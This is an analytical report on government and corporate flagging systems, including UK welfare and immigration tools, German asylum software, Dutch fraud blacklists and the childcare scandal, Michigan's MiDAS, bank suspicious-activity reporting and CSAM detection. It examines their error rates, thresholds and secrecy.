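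Schofield (2025), DWP's most senior official, told Parliament in *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing* that the department has no formal programme of random enquiries to measure how many advance requests are fraudulent. Schofield put the loss for 2024–25 at between £0 and £60 million, a range that DWP infers from its wider fraud statistics. DWP does sample its main benefits at random, and this sampling covered 91% of benefit spending in 2025–26, according to the National Audit Office's *DWP Report on Accounts* (2026). Outsiders would struggle to measure fraud in advances themselves. Trendall (2026), in *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, reports that DWP withheld 17 fields of the model's public transparency record, citing an exemption for information that could hamper the prevention or detection of crime.

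### Getting outcomes back from the authority

A law could require authorities to tell whoever made a referral how it turned out, which they often don't do now. When a member of the public reports benefit fraud, DWP confirms receipt and explains that it cannot share the outcome. Members of Parliament asked DWP to tell these people more. Dunton (2026) reports in *DWP rejects call for ‘more ambitious’ fraud and error reduction target* that DWP refused, saying that there is generally no lawful basis for doing so and that updates could prejudice an investigation.

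Those are good reasons not to tell a neighbour about someone's benefit claim, but they are weaker objections to giving a company annual totals of how many of its 200 referrals led to charges, proved unfounded or are still open. If the numbers are not too small, the company could use them to estimate its precision without anyone being identified. Its reviewers would learn little, though, because they would not know which referrals were wrong. Outcomes for individual cases would be more useful for training, but sharing them would give a private company new information about people who may be innocent.

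Case outcomes are also an imperfect measure of who cheated. Lighthouse Reports found that the Swedish agency investigated 5,520 cases of suspected fraud in the parental benefit in 2022 and referred 1,686 to the police. The following year, prosecutors reported outcomes for 1,054 cases, of which 249 (24%) had ended in a conviction or a plea bargain. The remaining 76% can't all be counted as false positives, because they could include people who cheated but whose intent nobody could prove, as well as people who made honest mistakes.

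The police also choose which referrals to pursue, so the problem of selective labels can recur at this stage. An officer may close a referral for lack of time and record "no further action". If the company counts that referral as a false positive, it will train its software to ignore similar cases. Outcome reports therefore need to distinguish referrals that the police investigated and found to be unfounded from those they never investigated.

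## How are asylum seekers and travellers flagged?

A welfare agency that doubts a claim can usually check it against payslips or bank records. An asylum office has much less evidence to check, because the events happened abroad and asking the home government about them could reveal the applicant's location to a persecutor. In Germany, 49.9% of asylum applicants in 2024 had no recognised identity papers, according to the opposition MPs whose questions the government answers in Deutscher Bundestag's *Ergänzende Informationen zur Asylstatistik für das Jahr 2025* (2026). Missing papers are weak evidence that a claim is unfounded. Excluding cases closed on formal grounds, 52.2% of applicants without papers received protection, compared with 59.3% of all applicants.

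Immigration authorities have therefore turned to software that looks for indirect signs, such as a dialect, the places a phone has been, or how often a couple has flown together.

### Choosing whom to remove first

The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) to suggest which cases staff should work on next. Eastern Eye (2024) reports that the tool has run since 2019–20, covers children as well as adults, and is used on a removal caseload of about 41,000 people.

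The *Decision notice* (2024) from the ICO, Britain's information regulator, settled a freedom-of-information dispute and describes in some detail how the tool works. A "business rule" selects records that meet certain conditions, managers can narrow the selection, and the software lists the results in order of priority. A member of staff accepts or rejects each recommendation, with no targets for either. Nothing happens to the person until staff also enter the action in a separate casework system. The Home Office says the tool is not trained on data, does no profiling, and never recommends granting or refusing an application or bail.

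As in Rotterdam's welfare department, the cut-off is wherever staff stop working down the list. People near the top have less time to find a lawyer or gather new evidence, because their removal comes up earlier. The notice describes no step at which anyone tells them about the recommendation.

Little is known about the tool's mistakes. Staff check a random sample of data from a feature or rule once a year, which is a sensible method, but the notice doesn't include the results. Campaigners fear that caseworkers accept the software's suggestions without checking them properly. Planting some unsuitable cases in the list and counting how many staff reject would test this better than publishing the share of recommendations they accept, since a high share could mean either good recommendations or careless staff. Privacy International, a campaign group, complained to the regulator about IPIC in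 August 2025. Computer Weekly reports that the group's 94-page submission also covers a tool for reviewing electronic monitoring.

The Home Office keeps the details secret because people who knew how it ranks cases could try to make theirs a low priority. The man who requested the details replied that nobody could do so without also knowing the weight of each factor and being able to control the facts. The regulator sided with the Home Office, which only had to show that disclosure "would be likely" to harm immigration control. Both arguments have some force, since nobody can change their date of birth, but the Home Office also mentions barriers that hold up action in a case, and a person might be able to create one.

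### Sham marriages

Registrars in Britain must refer a proposed marriage to the Home Office if either partner is a foreign national with limited or no immigration status. An automated triage system then gives each referral from England and Wales a "pass" or a "fail". Since April 2019 the Home Office has used a version developed through machine learning, according to the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Home Office algorithm to detect sham marriages may contain built-in discrimination* (2021).

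The Home Office has disclosed two of the triage's eight criteria: the number of journeys the couple have made together and the difference between their ages. According to an internal assessment quoted in the Upper Tribunal's *Public Law Project v Information Commissioner* (2024), many shared flights suggest a stronger relationship. Shared flights seem a weak guide for some of the people most likely to be referred, since a partner waiting for an asylum decision may be unable to travel. The model also draws on reports from registrars who noticed a couple behaving oddly.

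A fail is supposed to mean there are grounds for "reasonable suspicion" that the relationship isn't genuine. The judgment gives no score or probability for that phrase. The Home Office writes to every referred couple within 28 days of their giving notice to marry. It tells those who failed that they are under investigation and will probably not get permission to marry if they don't cooperate. But Public Law Project's *Legal action launched over sham marriage screening algorithm* says nobody tells them a machine was involved. The charity also doubts that a person reviews every fail.

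The standard of proof is higher for the investigation than for the triage. Under the Home Office's *Suitability* guidance, officials may refuse or cancel someone's permission to be in the country over a sham marriage only if they can show that the marriage is more likely than not a sham. A genuine couple can answer questions, produce photographs and call relatives, so this second stage should correct many false positives, but only after an intrusive inquiry and a postponed wedding.

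No error rate for the triage is public. Public Law Project says that Greeks, Bulgarians, Romanians and Albanians fail disproportionately often, and that the only evidence that they enter more sham marriages is the triage's own output. Their higher fail rate does not prove that more of their fail results are wrong. To find out, the Home Office would have to investigate a random sample of couples regardless of their triage result, as Sweden's Social Insurance Agency did with parents. In 2023, a lower tribunal accepted that there would be "some indirect discrimination" but refused to order disclosure of the other six criteria. The Upper Tribunal found no legal error in that decision.

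The Home Office gives a more specific reason for secrecy here than it does for IPIC. It says that criminal groups make money from arranging sham marriages, sometimes coerce vulnerable people into them, and would sell advice on how to pass. Yet the Home Office has disclosed the shared flights criterion, which a gang could satisfy by buying tickets. It has also disclosed the age gap criterion, which is much harder to fake, and told the regulator that it did so because the public had an interest in seeing how it justified possible discrimination by age.

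Organisations can sometimes challenge a system on behalf of people who don't know it has sorted them. In August 2020, the Home Office stopped using an algorithm that sorted visa applications, after the Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants brought a case alleging that it was discriminatory and irrational. The government withdrew the tool before a court could rule on it, as the title of UK Human Rights Blog's *Government Scraps Immigration “Streaming Tool” before Judicial Review* (2020) indicates. Travellers it had already sorted got no finding about their own applications.

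### Summaries of asylum interviews

The Home Office has also tested software that doesn't flag people but affects what officials notice. Its Asylum Case Summarisation tool uses a language model to summarise interview transcripts, which can run to 50 pages or more. If the transcript records two arrests but the summary includes only one, an official who reads the summary may think the applicant is lying when they later truthfully mention the second.

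The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) covers pilots held between May and December 2024. Technical specialists read every AI summary before any decision-maker saw it, and removed 9% as inaccurate or incomplete. The evaluation doesn't give the number of summaries they read, but decision-makers using the tool logged 334 cases. If the specialists read slightly more than 334 summaries, the margin of error on the 9% is about 3 percentage points either way.

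Another widely repeated figure, that 23% of users were not fully confident in the summaries they received, comes from a much smaller sample. It represents six of the 26 people who answered the survey in the first phase. The Home Office left out the six people who answered in the second phase.

A check of some of the finished decisions found that their quality was about the same with and without the tool, and none of the faults related to the summaries. This is mildly reassuring, but specialists had already removed the worst summaries before those decisions were made. If the Home Office used the tool without that step, about one case in eleven would have a faulty summary, and the official would have to read the transcript to spot the fault, though the summary is meant to save time reading it. The pilot summaries also gave no references to the transcript. Adding them would make checking faster.

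Nobody has shown which applicants the errors affect. The Home Office found no significant difference in outcomes for the most common nationality, but says the pilot was too small to test every group. Open Rights Group's *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026) raises the same question about nationality and language. The group also says the Home Office refused to disclose the instructions it gives the model. Applicants can't correct a summary because, according to a legal opinion reported by EIN, an immigration-law information service, officials don't share the output with them and apparently don't tell them that AI is involved.

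Computing's *Home Office AI tool for asylum decisions under fire* says the tool uses a model based on GPT-4, which was already old by 2026. A newer model might well make fewer mistakes, but the Home Office would need to repeat the specialists' check to find out. In April 2026 a member of parliament asked how the Home Office would keep faulty summaries away from caseworkers. The minister stressed in reply that officials cannot use the tool to decide a claim (Parallel Parliament, *Asylum*, 2026). According to another reply on Parallel Parliament, the Home Office had not yet put the tool into operational use.

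### Dialects and phones

Germany's Federal Office for Migration and Refugees (BAMF) uses two tools to check where applicants come from. For the first, an applicant describes a picture into a telephone handset, and software estimates the language or dialect as a list of percentages, such as 73% Levantine Arabic, 7% Kurdish and 5% Turkish. *KI-Einsatz beim BAMF* (Mrkaja, 2025) reports that the scientist who advises the project puts its accuracy at 86%, compared with almost 77% for human experts. The government reported an error rate of nearly 15% in 2018, so the tool may not have improved much since then.

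How often a mismatch means that somebody lied depends on the base rate of lying. Suppose, with invented figures, that 50 of 1,000 applicants lie about their origin, and that the software is right about 86% of the liars and 86% of the rest. It flags 43 liars and 133 honest people:

precision = 43 ÷ (43 + 133) ≈ 24%

If 200 of the 1,000 were lying, precision would be 61%. The human experts' precision would be lower in both cases, at 15% and 46%, so going back to them would not solve the problem.

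Better software could not prevent some mistakes. A BAMF official gave the researcher Stephan Scheel the example of Daraa, a Syrian city close to the Jordanian border. People on both sides speak the same dialect, so a recording cannot show whether someone is from Syria or Jordan, but of the two, only the Syrian could expect protection at the time. Mark Liberman, a linguist whose research centre supplied most of the tool's data, points out that many people mix several languages and that dialects have no clear borders. An adviser whose clients are mostly Afghans has seen Vietnamese appear in the results.

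BAMF says a result is only a hint and can neither confirm nor refute an applicant's account, but its training documents don't explain how to interpret the percentages. Each official therefore has to set their own threshold for how large a mismatch is suspicious. BAMF did not answer when Mrkaja asked whether an applicant could challenge the tool's assessment.

The second tool copies an applicant's phone, including messages, photos, contacts and saved passwords. Software produces a report with a map of where the phone has been. In the first half of 2023, 73% of these analyses gave no usable result. The government said in 2022 that the analyses "refuted" the applicant's stated identity in about 3% of cases. Such a result does not confirm that the applicant lied, because a phone bought second-hand or shared with relatives can have a history that isn't its owner's.

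Applicants know that BAMF has taken their phone. The form they sign warns that a refusal will usually end the asylum procedure, but it doesn't explain which data BAMF copies or who receives them. If the report contradicts what an applicant has said, officials raise the contradiction at the interview, and the applicant can explain it. This makes the phone analysis easier to contest than the other tools here, although it is the most intrusive. Scheel, who interviewed BAMF staff anonymously, says that some interviewers use the findings to intimidate applicants and draw them into contradictions, which would make the chance to explain much less useful.

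Germany's highest administrative court ruled in February 2023 that BAMF had acted unlawfully by analysing phones without first considering less intrusive methods. Parliament then changed the law to treat copying a phone and analysing it as separate steps. BAMF still copies the phones of people without a passport when they register, and analyses the data later if other methods fail. BAMF argues that the data can also help applicants without papers prove that their accounts are true. That benefit is probably the best argument for offering the analysis to people who want it.

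A German draft law of 25 June, the Bundesministerium des Innern's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zum Einsatz künstlicher Intelligenz in der Migrationsverwaltung* (2026), would go further by adding sections to the Asylum Act on automated monitoring of asylum procedures and automated matching against public data from the internet.

### Security flags in interview transcripts

A third German tool comes closest to the undisclosed flags that AI companies send to the police. It searches transcripts of asylum interviews for security-related information that could lead BAMF to deny someone asylum. If it raises an alert, the official handling the case can report the matter to the security authorities. Mrkaja found that applicants are not told that software analyses their words. For example, someone who described being forced to carry supplies for an armed group would not know that this had triggered an alert,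 so they could not respond by adding that they escaped at the first chance.

BAMF had spent more than €33 million on this tool by January 2025, but it keeps no statistics on how often the tool finds a real security matter or how often it is wrong. It considers independent monitoring unnecessary. It also says that the software learns from officials' feedback on its alerts. If so, somebody already records whether officials agree with the alerts, and counting those responses would take almost no work. The count would provide information that nobody has now, although it would measure only agreement.

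### The authorities' case

Governments have good reasons to want help screening applicants. Some people lie about their nationality, and gangs sell sham marriages. A country that misses a dangerous applicant may suffer an attack. Slow procedures also hurt genuine refugees, who can wait a year or more without knowing whether they may stay. The average German asylum procedure took 8.7 months in 2024, according to the Deutscher Bundestag, and 12.2 months in 2025, according to osna.fm's *Germany's BAMF Asylum Delays Spike to 12.2 Months*. In Britain, EIN reported in April 2025 that an appeal took nearly 50 weeks on average.

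The time savings measured so far are useful but small. Officials using the summarisation tool reviewed transcripts 23 minutes faster per case, and a second tool, which searches the Home Office's country guidance, saved another 37 minutes. Staff reported both figures themselves. If the two savings add up, the tools would save 10,000 hours over 10,000 cases, roughly what six officials work in a year. Hiring six more officials would reduce the backlog as much without adding a new source of error, although it would cost money every year.

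Authorities also stress that an official always makes the final decision. This is a safeguard when the official can check the flag against other evidence, as in a marriage investigation. It is much weaker for a dialect result, because officials use the software when they cannot tell for themselves where an applicant comes from. And when officials doubt an applicant's account for several reasons, they may not be able to say afterwards how much the software contributed to that doubt.

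### Return to persecution

A false positive in welfare usually costs money and months of worry. In asylum it can contribute to a refusal, and the refusal can end with the person back in the hands of the people they fled. Even a small chance of this outweighs almost everything else in the cost of a false flag. Suppose, again with invented figures, that an unnecessary inquiry does 1 unit of harm, a miss does 100, and a wrongful return to persecution does 1,000. If false flags never led to a wrongful return, the threshold would be 1 ÷ 101, or about 1%. If 2% of them do, the average false flag costs 1 + 0.02 × 1,000 = 21 units:

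threshold = 21 ÷ (21 + 100) ≈ 17%

An appeal that prevented half of those returns would lower the threshold to about 10%. For security flags, where a miss could allow an attack and might count for 10,000 units, the threshold would still be only 0.2%. That is a good reason to investigate weak signs of danger, but not to count them against the asylum claim itself, which is a separate decision with its own threshold.

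Asylum appeals overturn many refusals. According to the MPs' preface in Deutscher Bundestag, 15,424 people received protection in 2024 after BAMF had first refused them, 6,913 of them through the courts. Some of these refusals may have been right when BAMF made them, because conditions in a country can change and applicants can bring new evidence. In the first eleven months of 2025, courts granted some form of protection in 6,310 cases and refused it in 36,361, so about 15% of appeals decided on their merits succeeded. The average case took 14.3 months.

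These figures measure refusals, so they can't be used to work out how many flags were wrong. A court might decide that an applicant's account is believable without ever learning that a security alert or a faulty summary led to the official's doubts. The applicant then gets protection, but the agency doesn't find out that its software made a mistake, and any report already sent to the security authorities may stay on file. An applicant who loses may have spent the whole appeal answering the reasons in the refusal letter, without knowing that a flag had led to the refusal.

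Refugees' data can also end up outside a court's jurisdiction. Greek officials told Mrkaja and colleagues that police and coastguards routinely take refugees' phones and use the data for risk assessments, some of which go to the intelligence service. They said officers often share such data informally with countries outside the EU, through messaging apps, because the official route can take months. If any of it reached the government an applicant had fled, it could endanger relatives at home, and correcting the data later would not undo the harm.

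Wrongful returns rarely show up in the data agencies learn from. A person arrested on arrival is unlikely to be able to report back, and the deporting state has no routine way to find out.

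## How are people flagged for benefit fraud and suspicious banking?

Benefit fraud flags are better documented than wrongful deportations. The Dutch tax authority and the state of Michigan each flagged tens of thousands of people in the 2010s, and both later had to review their files to identify the people they had harmed. Banks also report customers they suspect, but the law forbids them to tell the customer, so outsiders have no comparable way to count the banks' mistakes.

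### The Dutch tax authority's secret list

From November 2013 to February 2020, the Dutch tax authority kept a database of possible fraudsters called the Fraude Signalering Voorziening (FSV, roughly "fraud alert facility"). Its staff consulted FSV when handling both taxes and benefits. FSV held more than 540,000 signals about over 270,000 people, hundreds of them children, according to *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2022). In that decision, the country's data protection authority fined the finance minister €3.7 million over the database.

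It took very little to get onto the list. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Blacklisting of FSV by Inland Revenue in violation of law* (2021) explains that the entries included anonymous tips and reports from members of the public as well as proven fraud. Staff sometimes entered a person because a municipality had asked for their income details, which had nothing to do with fraud. A threshold close to zero can make sense for a list of leads if somebody checks each lead before acting on it, but staff sometimes labelled people as fraudsters without a thorough investigation. When an investigation cleared someone, staff often failed to record the result, so the suspicion stayed on file.

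People on the list could face closer checks on their tax returns, wait a long time for a benefit or be refused it. The authority also automatically turned down their requests for a personal payment plan or a negotiated debt settlement. An automatic refusal ignores how strong the evidence is, so an anonymous tip could do as much damage as a proven fraud.

The tax authority's own inquiries found instructions that used Turkish, Moroccan or Eastern European nationality to select people for further tax checks. Gifts to mosques counted as a sign of risk, as did large deductions for medicines by people whose surnames ended in "-ić". The data protection authority found no reasonable justification for any of this.

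Nobody told people they were on the list, even when they formally asked to see their data. The tax authority concluded internally in January 2019 that FSV broke privacy law, but kept using the database for another year. It stopped only after the newspaper Trouw and the broadcaster RTL Nieuws revealed the list's existence, in 2020 according to DutchNews (2021).

By early 2022 the tax authority had written to about 200,000 of the people listed, but only about half of them had learned why they were listed. When the authority no longer knew why it had listed someone, it told them so. These people finally knew they had been listed, but without a reason they could hardly contest it.

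DutchNews' *Cash compensation for 13,000 people on tax office blacklist* (2025) reports modest payments, from €375 to over €1,000, to almost 13,000 people. The finance ministry says most of the others on the list, which had more than 300,000 people by this later count, suffered no disadvantage and will get an apology. That claim is hard to verify because FSV did not log changes that staff made to personal data, and staff regularly exported entries to separate files that the authority could not track.

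### The childcare benefits scandal

The same tax authority also scored parents who applied for childcare benefits. The Dutch state refunds part of the cost of childcare, up to 96% for families on low incomes. It pays in advance and works out the exact entitlement afterwards, so an honest parent can easily end up owing money. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes in detail the "risk classification model" that the authority introduced in 2013 to find incorrect applications.

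The model gave each application points for several dozen risk factors and added them up. Its developers had compared past applications that officials judged correct with ones they judged incorrect, so a new application scored higher the more it resembled the incorrect ones. The authority approved low-scoring applications automatically and sent the highest-scoring ones to an official. One of the factors was "Dutch citizenship: yes/no". The answer changed the score, which makes it difficult to accept the government's reply to Amnesty that considering citizenship did not make nationality a risk factor.

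A false flag did harm at once, because the authority suspended payments as soon as the model selected a family. The official who then reviewed the file received no information about why the score was high, and so could not rule out the suspicion. Parents had to send more evidence without knowing what had raised the suspicion, so they could not address it. When they asked what was missing, they often got no answer.

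The reviewer could look for any fault at all. A missing signature on a childcare contract was enough for the authority to reclaim everything it had paid, which could easily be tens of thousands of euros. Officials then applied a second threshold to parents labelled as fraudsters. If a parent had to repay more than €3,000, or had received more than €10,000 in a year, the authority assumed intent or gross negligence and refused to let them repay in instalments.

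The €3,000 rule measured the wrong thing, because the size of a debt is almost no indication of whether somebody meant to cheat. Poorer families tended to owe more because they had received more. The tax authority used the rule to get through thousands of requests for payment plans faster.

The authority also had a financial reason to flag more people. Its fraud detection had to pay for itself out of the money it recovered, so benefits wrongly taken back from honest families helped to meet that target. The authority was therefore counting as income some of what the cost formula counts as harm from false positives.

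Officials sometimes extended suspicion to a whole nationality. After one alert about 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality, they investigated all 6,047 Ghanaian applicants. Even if the alert had been entirely correct, it gave grounds to suspect at most one in 40 of the people investigated.

Families fell into debt and lost their homes, and some parents lost custody of their children. The scandal became public in 2018. In December 2020, a parliamentary committee called the injustice unprecedented, and the cabinet resigned the following month. The data protection authority later fined the tax authority €2.75 million for discriminatory practices in the affair, according to Associated Press' *Record fine for Dutch tax office over personal data list* (2022).

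Amnesty rightly doesn't blame all of this on the model. A more accurate score would have sent fewer honest families into the process, but the repayment rules would have been just as ruinous for those selected, whether by software or by an official.

### Compensating the wrong people

The government promised at least €30,000 to each parent it had wrongly accused. It expected several thousand victims but paid 44,000 people. In June 2026 the newspaper NRC reported that at least 20,000 of them had not been victims, citing seven closely involved sources and internal emails and memos (NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026)). At €30,000 each, the payments to those 20,000 would total at least €600 million.

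The dispute is about whether parents were notified. The government treated parents as victims if the tax authority had stopped their benefit without sending a "stop letter", because those parents had no chance to show that they weren't committing fraud. Officials warned from the start that many of these parents had in fact received letters, and in 2026 the government's audit service confirmed that the records of the letters were accurate. NRC's sources say that the responsible state secretaries blocked the use of those records, and that politicians and senior officials feared accusations of treating citizens unfairly again. The ministry says it cannot know how many payments were wrong without reassessing every file.

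Parents who got a stop letter may still have been treated unfairly, since the authority often refused to explain what was wrong with a claim. Some may well have been falsely accused. The episode also shows that late corrections are prone to error too. A family that could have answered a specific question in 2014 had to rely, years later, on officials' assumptions about missing post.

The state may still owe more, because a court in The Hague ruled that it is liable for harm to the children of an affected parent. Three members of parliament asked the government about the ruling in December 2026 (van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti (2026), in *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*).

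### SyRI's cut-off score

Another Dutch system, Systeem Risico Indicatie (SyRI), linked records from different public bodies to look for fraud in benefits, taxes and employment. Municipalities, benefit agencies, the tax authority and the immigration service could request a SyRI project, usually aimed at a particular neighbourhood. The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020) recounts the state's description of how the system worked. Each risk indicator earned points, and a case became a potential hit only if its total reached a cut-off fixed in advance. Analysts then examined the hits, removed errors and sent the remaining names to the authorities as "risk reports".

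The state said that it gave rarer indicators more points. If that was the main basis for the points, it was a poor one. A rare indicator is a reason for suspicion only if it is more common among fraudsters than among honest people. Few people receive a lump sum from a dead relative, for instance, but that doesn't mean that most who do are committing benefit fraud.

Nobody informed the people named in risk reports, which could stay in use for up to two years. They could ask whether they were in the register, but they would first have had to suspect that they were. The authorities had to report the results of their SyRI investigations to the ministry within 20 months, a useful requirement that AI companies' police referrals lack. Those results still had the problem of selective labels, especially as the state confirmed that it had used SyRI only in "problem districts".

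On 5 February 2020 the court struck down the legislation behind SyRI for violating the right to private life. The judges objected that outsiders could not check the indicators, the model or how it had been validated, and so could not tell whether it discriminated. They also found it difficult to see how a person could defend themselves against a risk report. The state pointed to the analysts' check for false positives, but the court considered this insufficient, partly because the analysts' method of making the final selection was also secret. The judges accepted that fraud was a serious problem and did not object to risk profiles as such.

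### Michigan's automated fraud findings

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency used a $47 million system called MiDAS to issue findings of fraud between October 2013 and August 2015, many of them without any human decision. Government Technology reports that people accused of fraud faced quadruple penalties, deductions from wages and seized tax refunds.

News coverage often gives MiDAS an error rate of 93%. That figure comes from a partial review of 22,427 cases, reported in FOX 17's *State overturns thousands of unemployment fraud cases, repays millions* (2016). The state's full review, announced in Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), covered every unappealed fraud penalty from the period and found a lower but still very high rate. The reversal counts in the table are calculated from the published percentages.

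| How the agency decided the case | Cases reviewed | Findings reversed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | about 34,200 | 85% |
| Software, then an investigator | 22,589 | about 9,900 | 44% |
| Both | 62,784 | about 44,100 | 70% |

Investigators seem to have helped, but the table can't show how much because the cases they handled may have differed from the rest. Even with an investigator involved, more than two in five findings were reversed when rechecked, and all of those cases would have met a standard requiring "human review".

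Most of the people whose fraud findings the agency reversed had been overpaid but had not meant to cheat. In other cases, an employer had reported a worker's wages for a whole quarter, and the agency later learned that the worker had not earned them in the weeks they claimed benefits. The software therefore often flagged cases that needed explaining but were not fraud. A mismatch between a wage record and a claim is a good reason to send someone a question, but it is weak evidence of intent, so a fraud penalty needs a much higher threshold than a letter does.

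Only 15% of the software's unappealed findings stood. Under the formula for thresholds, penalising people who have a 15% chance of being fraudsters makes sense only if letting one fraudster off is at least 0.85 ÷ 0.15, or almost six, times as bad as penalising one innocent person. That is hard to defend when the fraudster costs the state some money and the innocent person has just lost a job.

People accused by MiDAS could appeal, unlike people on a secret list. But appeals resolved only 4,955 cases from the period, about 7% of the total, and most of the findings that nobody appealed turned out to be wrong. An agency that assumed people who didn't appeal accepted the findings would have concluded that its software worked well. With so few appeals, the right to appeal did little to justify a lower threshold.

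The review may have reversed some correct findings, since the agency had new leaders and was under heavy political pressure, and intent is hard to prove from old files. But the original findings would look acceptable only if leniency explained a very large share of the reversals.

False positives brought in revenue for the government, as they did in the Netherlands, and this may have delayed the correction. The state fund that received penalties and interest grew from a little over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016), and the legislature took $10 million from it to help balance the budget.

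Since August 2015, trained staff have made every fraud finding, and they contact the claimant or employer if they need more information. The full review led to refunds of more than $20.8 million. In 2015, claimants sued over money taken without due process. A court did not approve their settlement until January 2024, and about 3,000 people will share $20 million, according to Carr (2024), in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency’s Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*.

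### From a bank alert to a report

Banks look for money laundering by running payments through monitoring software. Some programs apply simple rules, such as raising an alert when a customer makes several cash deposits just below the amount banks must report, or when money arrives and leaves within hours. Others compare customers' activity with their own past behaviour or with that of similar customers. An analyst looks at each alert and either closes it or investigates further. If the bank then suspects a crime, it sends a suspicious activity report to the national financial intelligence unit, which makes the reports available to investigators.

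The legal threshold for reporting is suspicion, well short of proof. It has to be low because a bank can see a payment but often not the reason for it. A market trader and a drug dealer may both pay in a bag of cash every Monday. Banks can also face penalties for missing a launderer, so they have another reason to report doubtful cases.

Banks seldom learn which of their alerts were true, so the industry's often-repeated claim that 95% of alerts are false deserves caution. A bank can count how many alerts its analysts closed without filing a report, but that measures how often the analysts disagreed with the software.

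The share of alerts that a bank calls false can differ from the share that are actually false. Suppose software raises alerts on 10,000 customers, and analysts close 9,500 of the alerts and report the other 500 customers. The bank would call 95% of its alerts false. But if 100 of the reported customers and 50 of the others are laundering money, the precision of the alerts is 1.5%, not the 5% that the bank's figure implies. The precision of the reports is 20%, and the analysts have missed a third of the launderers the software found.

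Even if the 95% figure for bank alerts were accurate, it would be much less alarming than the 85% for MiDAS, because a customer may lose nothing if an analyst closes the alert the same day, whereas a MiDAS finding came with a penalty. A bank can therefore reasonably set a low threshold for alerts, provided it sets a higher one for anything that affects the customer, such as freezing a payment or closing an account.

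It would be more useful to know how many reports are unfounded, but the authorities rarely tell banks what happened to a particular report. Counting the reports that investigators use wouldn't show how many are unfounded, because an unused report may become useful years later when the same account appears in another case.

Some banks now use language models to gather a customer's records and draft the analyst's write-up. This could improve decisions if analysts use the time saved to look for innocent explanations. It could also make a weak suspicion quicker to report and more convincing to read. A model trained on analysts' past decisions will learn their mistakes, such as letting the 50 launderers in the example go.

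### Why the bank says nothing

American and British law both forbid a bank to tell customers that it has reported them. In Britain this offence is called tipping off. The law also generally protects the bank from being sued over a report that proves wrong (a "safe harbour").

The case for secrecy is stronger for reports of suspicious banking than for a benefits blacklist. A benefit claimant who learns of an inquiry still has a claim on file that officials can check, but a launderer can move money abroad within minutes and warn everyone else involved. Someone who learns which payment prompted a report also learns how to disguise the next one. Bank staff who report violent criminals also have reason to fear for their safety. A report that looks trivial by itself can help investigators connect accounts at several banks, but only if the account holders carry on as usual.

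Most of these reasons weaken once an investigation is over, although a warning might still reveal the bank's methods. Permanent silence therefore needs a better justification than silence during an investigation, particularly if the report stays in a database that other officials can search. FSV is an example of the harm that can result when nobody records that a suspicion was unfounded.

Customers are most likely to notice that something is wrong when a bank closes their account. A bank may do this because it has reported them, or because checking their payments costs more than it earns from them. The letter often gives no reason, so the customer can't tell which applies. Staff may say nothing in either case to avoid any risk of tipping off a suspect, so a rule meant to protect investigations can also hide a commercial decision or a mistake.

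Under the ban, a bank can still ask questions as long as it doesn't reveal a report or an investigation. Before deciding whether to report an unusual deposit, it can ask where the money came from, and the market trader can send a photograph of the stall and a few weeks of receipts. This is not an appeal, and customers who don't know what is at stake may answer carelessly or not at all, but it lets an honest customer correct a mistake before the bank passes it on.

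## What happens after a report of child sexual abuse material?

An online service that finds suspected child sexual abuse material usually reports the user without asking anything, whereas a bank can ask a customer about an odd deposit before deciding whether to report it. American law requires companies to report such material once they become aware of it, but not to search for it. The reports go to the CyberTipline, which the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) runs. According to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*, 21.3 million reports arrived in 2025, all but about 170,000 of them from companies.

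Most reports begin when software scans an uploaged image or video. An employee may look at what the software flags, or the company may send the report automatically. NCMEC tries to work out where the user is and makes the report available to the police there. American companies have customers all over the world, so 77% of the 2025 reports concerned uploads from outside the United States. The police then decide which reports to open first and whether to investigate. The user often doesn't know about the report unless the company closes the account or an officer comes to their home.

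### Known files and new ones

Companies detect this material by comparing uploads with lists of known files or by running classifiers to find uncatalogued material, and many do both. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation abuse* describes using both methods, with a classifier from Thorn, a child-safety charity.

Recognising a known file by its hash, a string of digits that software computes from the file, is called a hash match. With the strictest kind of hash, changing a single pixel produces a different result, so an abuser can avoid a match by cropping the picture. Services therefore also use perceptual hashes, which change little when somebody resizes or compresses an image. Meta's PDQ, one of the tools listed in OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind*, reduces an image to 256 bits, and software reports a match if the number of bits that differ from a catalogued image's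 hash is below a set threshold. Raising that threshold from 20 bits to 40, for example, catches more altered copies but also more unrelated pictures.

With a sensible limit, unrelated pictures seldom match, so mistakes in the hash list are probably a bigger worry. NCMEC's analysts review a file at least three times before adding its hash to the list they share with companies, which held over 12.1 million hashes at the end of 2025. If each of three reviews let through 5% of innocent pictures, and the reviewers erred independently, one in 8,000 innocent pictures reviewed would end up on the list. The true rate could be higher, because a picture that misleads one reviewer, such as a picture of an adult who looks 16, is likely to mislead the others too. A wrong entry flags everyone who shares that picture on any service that uses the list, but deleting the entry corrects the mistake for all of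 them.

A correct match can also give a false impression of the user. Some people forward an abuse video because it horrifies them, and some messaging apps save whatever a group chat receives. The file is illegal in these cases, but the user may not be the kind of offender the police are looking for.

Hash matching misses every new file, which is a serious weakness because a new image may show a child who is still being abused. Catalogued images can be decades old, and NCMEC has received images of one child more than 1.4 million times over 20 years.

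Classifiers can find new images, but they have to infer what a picture shows, and family photos of a bath or a beach can resemble abuse material. Their mistakes are also harder to correct, because each wrongly flagged family has a different photo and clearing one family doesn't help clear another.

### OpenAI's new classifier

On 16 November 2026 OpenAI released a classifier that detects child sexual abuse images and is free for vetted organisations. It also published a model card, a document that describes how a model was trained and how well it performs. ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) calls this the first for any such classifier. ROOST makes free safety software and worked with OpenAI on the launch.

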